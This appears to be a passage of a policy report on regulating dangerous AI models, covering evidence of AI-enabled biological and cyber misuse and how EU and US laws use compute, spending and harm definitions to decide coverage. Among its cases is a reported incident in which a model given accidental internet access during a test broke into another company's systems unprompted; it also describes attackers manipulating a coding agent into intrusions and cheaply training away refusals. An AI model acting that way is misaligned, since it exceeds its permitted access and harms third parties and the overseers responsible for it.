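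In an outside review, MCNAIR criticised the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, for depending on tests that need many hours of expert labour. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May 2026, and they called for third-party assessment. Third-party assessment would also reduce a conflict of interest, since a company that finds its own model too dangerous may have to delay selling it.

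There is little evidence of biological misuse. Dustin Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several scientists whose research could have contributed to a weapon. Anthropic could not tell whether they were working on one, because the same research can lead to a vaccine. Even if all of them meant harm, these cases would be evidence that people tried to build a weapon, not that anyone finished one.

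### What models can do in hacking tests

Developers can test hacking ability more directly than biological ability, because a simulated computer network is close to a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview, the private version of Mythos from April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

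AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, that increase could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had solved that simulation before.

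These tests measure what a model can do under favourable conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring. A company with a competent security team might notice the intruder at step 5. Many small organisations have no such team, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for them.

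Anthropic's own results for Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Mythos*, include working attacks on previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. These attacks are stronger evidence than solving a puzzle, because the software's designers had tried to keep intruders out. But they do not measure uplift, which depends on who gets the model. A leading intelligence agency already has people who find such flaws, so it would gain less than a teenager with a grudge.

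Capability has also risen faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 the institute estimated that capability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

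### Attacks that used AI

In cybersecurity, unlike in biology, the misuse of AI models has documented victims. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" (Fortune, 2025). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the attackers got into government and infrastructure systems in several countries. People chose the targets and directed the final theft of data, but the model did much of the work in between, including deciding where to look next.

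Attackers with fewer resources soon worked in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected Russian spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group broke into one software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A single French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions.

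These cases are evidence of harm, but weaker evidence that AI made the attackers more capable, because nobody saw the same attackers try without it. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. The lone activist's case is stronger evidence, since Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators can read the attackers' requests, so their judgement is informed, but they work for the company and describe their cases as notable rather than typical.

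Anthropic has also tried to measure the trend. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The score mixes the three quantities. It gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for the model's capacity to help, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences, so an account could score 70 out of 100 without having hurt anyone. How the accounts used AI is more informative than their total scores. Most of these attackers used it mainly to prepare. 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools such as malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in.

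Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, which concerned illicit distillation, involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or the company may have missed some abuse. Either way, the recorded damage came from more widely available models, so it gives little idea of what attackers could do with unrestricted use of the strongest ones.

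AI can also do a great deal of work for an attacker who still fails. The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

### Why more known flaws need not mean more attacks

People often cite the number of newly discovered software flaws as a sign of danger. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws, added more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November. Specialists had expected fewer. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites a forecast, updated mid-year, of about 66,000 for all of 2026, and links the surge partly to discovery with AI.

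Attackers use very few of these flaws. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, by the security firm VulnCheck, found first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the flaws recorded in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

An entry in the catalogue often means that someone has reported a flaw so that the product's owner can fix it. Many flaws are in obscure products or are hard to exploit. An attacker also needs only one way in, and may not need a flaw at all. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys. The growing supply of published attack code is also less alarming than it looks. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff reviewed thousands of supposed examples and found that AI-written fakes were common and that many entries contained no attack code.

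Attackers have also exploited few of the flaws found with AI. Of the 1,061 that VulnCheck could attribute to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders. Only 126 of these had become catalogue entries by the time of the report, and attackers had exploited one. But these figures cover only flaws found with AI, so they leave out attacks in which a criminal uses a model to exploit a flaw that a human found. They are therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers.

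Attacks can also increase while the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady or falls. If attackers used 1,000 of 50,000 flaws one year and 1,400 of 100,000 the next, the share would fall from 2% to 1.4% while the number rose by 40%. Something like this may be happening. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%. Google's threat intelligence group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

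Defenders are also struggling to fix security flaws quickly enough. According to the security company Tenable's summary of Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and the median time to fix a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43. Attackers can use public listings to find flaws that haven't been fixed yet, so a surge in flaws reported by well-meaning researchers can help attackers if repairs are slow.

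The catalogue also omits flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. These flaws will not appear in any statistics unless a defender also finds them or catches the group using them.

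## How do laws use training compute and company size to decide which models are covered?

Most laws and bills that single out powerful models start with training compute, and several add a test based on the developer's revenue or spending. They start with compute because a law that applies before a model's release needs a test that developers can use by then. An eight-week laboratory trial is too slow, and a hacking test requires a finished model.

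### Why legislators chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main case for using compute to decide which models are covered. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. The calculation takes little effort and gives a single number, which a company that rents out the chips can check without learning the developer's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms that could never afford to reach it.

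The link between compute and danger is looser. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute grows. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities, some of them dangerous, but a particular ability can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scaling laws do not predict how much compute a model needs before it can help someone make a virus.

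The common American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is not based on measurements of when models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, also used this threshold, and most of the bill's supporters defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. That reasoning is good enough to justify asking a developer questions, but it only weakly supports forbidding the developer to build a model.

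### Three invented models

For most language models, a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, which in some models is only part of the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more per weight.

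| Invented model | Active weights (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (C) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small (distilled) | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, so they cover only Large. The European Union treats 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose and 10^25 as a sign that it poses systemic risk. By these thresholds, Large and Medium would be classed as systemic-risk models and Small as an ordinary general-purpose model.

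Developers can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Training Large would take about 28,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed for 100 days.

Both methods are approximate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, but they do not bind the courts. They accept an error of up to 30%. If an American regulator allowed the same margin, the true figure for Large could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, so its developer could not be sure that the law applied.

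### What counts as training

The estimate for Small covers only its own training run. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by an AI) if that data is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

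Counting the compute used to generate training data can change a model's legal class. Suppose that Large generated all 10 trillion tokens of Small's training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so the data took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which raises Small's total to about 2.2 × 10^25. That puts Small above the European threshold, although its own training used less than a fifth of the threshold amount. If Medium had generated the data instead, Small's total would be only 5.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

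But developers don't have to count synthetic data that anyone can download, or the compute used to train the teacher model. If someone else had published the same 10 trillion tokens, Small would be back at 1.8 × 10^24 and in a different legal class, even though its abilities would be the same. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This is a sensible practical reason, but it has nothing to do with danger. A developer that buys a rival's outputs through hosted access usually doesn't know how many weights the rival's model uses, so it can only guess at the compute used to generate them.

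Heim and Koessler would avoid these puzzles by counting only pre-training compute. In 2024 they found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to total training compute, so leaving it out made little difference. That argument had weakened by mid-2025, when, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought post-training took 10% to 20% of the total and many expected the share to rise.

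Ball and Ramakrishnan write that legislators would also have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all later use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. Each American state could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another, even if both used the same 10^26 threshold.

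### The European test for systemic risk

In Europe, a model above the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to fall in the legal category, which is models with "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue at the same time, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

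Medium's developer would have a reasonable argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. That is 19 times Medium's training compute. But if Medium performed as well as the best models of its day, the argument would fail despite the model's low compute.

A developer can't have a model excluded from the category by citing the model's safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. Explosives law similarly applies to explosives in a locked store. This is the right approach to regulating dangerous technology, because users can sometimes remove safeguards.

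The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of weights, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of the criteria concerns compute.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3's training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. President Biden's 2023 order would have covered such a model automatically, because it had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European route is harder because the Commission would have to find that ESM3's capabilities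 or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a protein model may be excellent at one dangerous task but useless at almost everything else.

The fixed number therefore probably matters more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a definite cut-off and the other criteria do not. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted this, and the Commission's priorities support it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

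Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists many amendments to the Act that took effect in July, none of them to this threshold. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August.

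### American thresholds for compute, cost and company size

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado compares the state laws, which have converged on California's wording. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computing and models distilled from them. Amendments in March 2026 removed both the cost threshold and the distillation provision. New York might once have covered Small as a model distilled from Large, but now Small's compute alone would exclude it.

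The other entries in the table come from two bills in Congress. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan) describes one, and *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes the other.

| Law or bill | Status | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | None |
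| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or designation by the Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in revenue for the strictest rules |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Enacted | 10^26 FLOP | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 FLOP | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | 10^26 FLOP, including later substantial modifications | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
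| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $100 million in training cost | None reported |

As chips get cheaper, a model can be trained with more compute before it reaches a threshold set in dollars, while a threshold set in FLOP stays the same. Suppose a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour and runs them at half their top speed. Large then costs about $135 million to train, Medium $27 million and Small $2 million, so only Large meets the $100 million test in the AI Kill Switch Act. If the price falls to $1 an hour, Large costs $67 million and no longer meets the test, though its abilities are the same. This helps keep smaller companies outside the law, but it also exempts models that are just as dangerous as those the law used to cover.

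The developer tests also produce odd results. Two invented companies, Seller and Lab, have each trained a model like Large. Seller earns $600 million a year and has spent $500 million on AI development in three years. Lab earns $5 million a year and has spent $4 billion of its investors' money in the same period, including $2 billion in the past year.

| | Seller | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules in California, New York and Illinois | Covered | Not covered |
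| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Not covered | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act places a company in its large tier only if both its revenue and its spending over 36 months are high enough. Seller has spent too little to qualify and Lab has earned too little, but both would still be "frontier developers" with lighter duties. Of these three tests, only the one based on spending alone identifies Lab, which could be building the more powerful system.

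Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it is an unreliable guide to what the company is building, especially if the company keeps its best models to itself and sells nothing.

### How many models cross each threshold

No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations of training compute when the Biden administration chose that threshold in October 2023. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified as reaching it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes a separate forecast of model counts by projecting the world's total spending on compute and dividing it among models of different sizes.

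| Threshold | Known models in the first half of 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | None given |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and another 22 that may be above it | 165 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios), Epoch AI |
| | | 81 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 45 to 148), Kumar and Manning |
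| | | Over 200 by the start of 2030 (61 to 528 across scenarios), Epoch AI |

Both forecasts predict that a threshold that once covered almost no models will soon cover dozens. These counts don't show how many companies will be covered, because one company may train several of the models. They also leave out many variants. Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

The current counts are uncertain too, because developers often do not publish their compute. When Epoch AI lacks better evidence, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. In a check against models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so an outsider couldn't tell which side of the American threshold the model was on.

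*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing regimes gives regulators an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. A cloud company could check its customers' figures, as Heim and Koessler point out, but this doesn't help with a developer that owns its data centres.

A law could keep the number of covered models stable by setting its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of 10 of the largest run would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. However, a model would no longer be covered once much larger ones appeared, even if it could still help someone make a biological weapon.

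### Getting the same abilities with less training

A fixed threshold also misses more capabilities over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in about two and a half years, and 10^24 in five. The threshold will then cover a growing number of models that are far behind the frontier, but it will miss new models that have abilities that once required 10^26 FLOP.

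This makes it hard to say which way the threshold should move. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but that regulators should raise it if experience shows that models just above it are harmless or if small companies start to cross it. The EU can move its threshold either way. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, gives them no matching power to lower them. That would protect small developers but would not account for efficiency gains.

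Developers can also save compute deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much several techniques save:

- **Reusing a model.** Training a new model with the help of an existing one, as in distillation, can cut the compute by a factor of up to about 10. They suggest that regulators take this into account. If a regulator multiplied Small's compute by 10, the result would be 1.8 × 10^25, above the European threshold.
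- **Expanding a model.** Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves 20% to 76%. Even a 20% saving would take Large down to 9.6 × 10^25, just below the American threshold.
- **Spending more on each answer.** A developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power per answer can often match a model trained with about 100 times as much compute. On this estimate, Small could perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

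The last technique is the hardest to fit into a law, because the extra computing happens after training and the user may pay for it. It is too expensive for serving millions of customers with a small model, but an attacker may need good answers to only a few dozen questions.

People who modify someone else's model are also mostly outside the European rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they become responsible as providers only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If they can't find or estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, they use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For someone modifying Medium, the limit is 8 × 10^24 FLOP of further training under the normal rule and about 3.3 × 10^24 under the fallback. The rule rightly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records,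 but it also exempts someone who trains away a model's refusals, since that takes far less compute than either limit.

### Compute as a filter

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the law should consider a model's cost and computations at all, or should evaluate its actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, argues that a regulator needs to do both. The regulator would use compute to choose which models to test, then base any restrictions on the results. Heim and Koessler recommend much the same system.

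The argument for a compute threshold is mainly about cost. If a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities cost $1 million per model, testing the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP would cost $324 million, while testing the 33 above 10^25 would cost $33 million. Without a filter, a startup would have to pay for the same tests as Google, even if nobody seriously expected its model to be dangerous. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release.

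If a law uses compute only as a filter to select which models must be tested, that answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers of harmless models above the threshold only have to pay for some tests. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because no one is required to test it.

OpenAI's o1-mini shows how a compute threshold could miss a capable model. OpenAI released it alongside the larger o1 in September 2024, and both models could "think" at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it would almost certainly have been too small for SB 1047 to cover. Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably below even 10^25 FLOP.

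A regulator that had tested o1 would at least have known that such abilities existed. A filter based on compute has a good chance of catching new abilities early, because they have usually appeared first in the largest training runs. It is much worse at tracking those abilities as they spread to smaller models. The Transformer article explicitly sets aside the problem of spread, but that problem may matter more for misuse, since most attackers will use whatever is cheap and easy to get.

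The article's remedies are to count the compute used in reinforcement learning or in answering questions, or to cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The performance rule would cover o1-mini if it performed well enough. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing, and the threshold was supposed to avoid that expense.

### Regulating the company instead

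Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer through a $1 billion spending test, which applies to spending in the previous calendar year and planned spending in the current one. A covered company's duties could extend to everything risky it does. OpenAI, for example, would be covered whether or not o1-mini had crossed a threshold.

They compare AI with finance. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, which works because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because their products change quickly and one bad decision inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one. AI developers look more like banks because they keep modifying their models, connecting them to new tools and using them to build the next generation.

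Rules that are applied to one model at a time can also miss risks that come from combining models. A company might have one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Both might fall outside a legal definition of a dangerous model, yet an employee or an intruder could use them together. Dozens of small models working together raise the same difficulty.

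Another argument for a test based on spending is that it gives a company no reason to stay ignorant about its own models. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, a developer could avoid it by not looking for them. Compute thresholds have the same advantage, so this is an argument against using dangerous properties as the first test, rather than for choosing spending over compute.

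Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. This is only partly convincing, because a fixed dollar threshold will catch more companies as spending rises, even if the biggest spenders stay the same. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If all of that counted as AI development, a single quarter would almost meet the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold, which the bill measures over three years. Some of it probably would not count, because Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers.

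The main weakness of company-based rules is that people who spend very little can still be dangerous. A group that distils a strong model for $2 million, or removes the safeguards from an open-weight one, falls far below a threshold of $1 billion a year. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such groups would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses. Company-based rules are therefore better suited to dangers that arise inside the largest developers, such as loss of control or model theft, than to misuse of models that are already widely available.

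The American texts use compute to identify developers, then revenue or spending to decide which of them have heavier duties. This spares a small company that trains one large model from the strictest rules, and it is easier to administer than a test of danger. But a developer must first cross 10^26 FLOP, so the combined test has the same gaps as the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue that trained only models like Medium would have no duties under these laws, however capable those models were.

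## Can the covered category be defined by what a model can do?

A small model can be dangerous without coming near any compute threshold, so some American laws, bills and orders describe dangerous models by what they can do. President Biden's 2023 order listed dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, start from the harm a model might contribute to. President Trump's 2026 order relies on a score in a classified test. These criteria are closer to legislators' concerns than compute is, but they are harder to apply and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

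### A list of dangerous capabilities

Executive Order 14110 called its category "dual-use foundation models". In the definition, which LawAI quotes in full, such a model has learned from broad data, has at least "tens of billions" of weights and works in many contexts. It also shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

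- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The weapons and cyber examples describe misuse, and the evasion example describes loss of control. The words "such as" introduce the list, so officials could have argued that an unlisted skill also qualified. That would have helped a regulator facing a new danger, but a developer could never have been sure that its model was outside the category.

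Under the weapons example, it would have been hard to prove that a model "substantially" lowered the barrier for non-experts. A regulator could not have told from the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for instance, whether the barrier had fallen at all. The example also leaves out models that mainly help trained scientists, although the definition's general wording might have covered them.

The definition handled safeguards better, because it covered a model even if its developer had added technical protections against dangerous use. The phrase about easy modification also covered an open-weight model whose refusals anyone could train away, but the order did not define "easily", which might mean an afternoon of fine-tuning or a month.

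Companies could work out whether they had to report without any of this wording. The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting duty, and it set a compute threshold to apply in the meantime. LawAI explains that this threshold was the only test for general-purpose models.

### Starting from the harm

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", and Counsel Stack, a legal research website, reproduces its definition. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is nearly the same. In both, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

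- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property.
- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three listed things, which the table calls pathways.

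| Pathway | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Type of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Assistance "that is not publicly available" with any of these or a cyber weapon | Misuse |
| Unsupervised conduct | A cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | The same | Misuse or loss of control |
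| Evading control | The model escapes the control of its developer or user | The same | Loss of control |

Unsupervised conduct can be either misuse or loss of control, because the wording depends on whether a human was overseeing the model, regardless of what that human intended. It is misuse when a thief tells an agent to rob a bank and leaves it unsupervised, and loss of control when an agent breaks into the bank while doing an unrelated job.

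An incident in the summer of 2026 fits the second description. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a contractor's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model access to the internet during a cybersecurity test. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes, though nobody had told it to attack that company. The break-in would count as a catastrophe only if it had caused over $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people.

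Both texts have a lower category for events like this, the "critical safety incident". In SB 53, a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, which seems wise, since a harmless escape can be a sign that a harmful one is possible.

**Human-directed hacking.** SB 53 leaves cyber weapons out of its first pathway, so a cyberattack counts only if it happens with no meaningful human oversight. People directed the key steps of the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, so California's definition would probably not cover a similar attack even if it did $2 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act would close most of this gap by adding cyber weapons, but its list of definitions omits the term. The term may be hard to apply to a program that finds flaws in a bank's network, because a gang could use it to attack the bank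 and the bank could use it to improve its security.

The damage floor is a fixed sum, but whether an attack meets it depends on how a court counts incidents. Suppose attackers break into one software provider and use it to reach 200 customers, each of which loses $6 million. The damage is $1.2 billion and meets the floor if the court counts one incident, but each loss is far below the floor if it counts 200. The FRONTIER Act also excludes losses in the value of shares, so an attack that cuts a company's market value by $3 billion but costs $200 million to repair would not meet the floor.

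Neither definition explains how large a contribution must be to count as material. Suppose a gang carries out an attack with a malicious program written by a model, but the gang has a programmer who could have written it in a week. A court would probably find a material contribution if it asked whether the model played a part in the attack, but it might not if it asked what difference the model made. The second test is closer to the reason for regulating models, which is uplift, but it requires evidence of what would have happened without the model.

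Both texts exclude information that anyone can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore isn't responsible if its model repeats a textbook, but it can't rely on the exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answer. The exclusion gives a developer less protection when its model explains what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph, because no textbook contains that advice.

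The FRONTIER Act's weapons pathway also requires that the assistance be "not publicly available", but omits the words about foundation models. A developer might argue that help is already public if a free model provides it. A literal reading would even let a developer make its own model's assistance public by publishing the weights. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the bill's purpose, but a few extra words would remove the doubt.

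These harm definitions also don't determine which models the law covers. In both texts, catastrophic risk can arise only from a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definitions specify which dangers developers above that threshold should assess. It is sensible not to base coverage on risk, which, as LawAI points out, is even harder to measure than capability. But this means that a smaller model cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, whatever it helps someone do.

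### A score on a classified test

Executive Order 14409 leaves the definition of a "covered frontier model" to officials. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

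The public knows who decides which models are covered and what kind of ability they measure, but not which tasks the models attempt, what tools they get or what score puts a model in the category. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define the category. The briefing warns of gaps in coverage if officials draw the criteria narrowly or major developers decline to take part.

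The order also called for a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers, which the White House finished in August 2026 but did not publish. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it has its own definition of a covered model, which is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

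This does not match the order. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so it does not cover a model that is excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking, even though such a model could well be a national security risk. Nothing in the order's text excludes open-weight models.

A later *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reports that the White House did not let even the companies at the meeting scan or photograph the final document, so they have had to rely on memory. One source summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". That may be enough for OpenAI, which can call the officials involved, but a company that was not invited cannot read the definition or ask anyone what it means.

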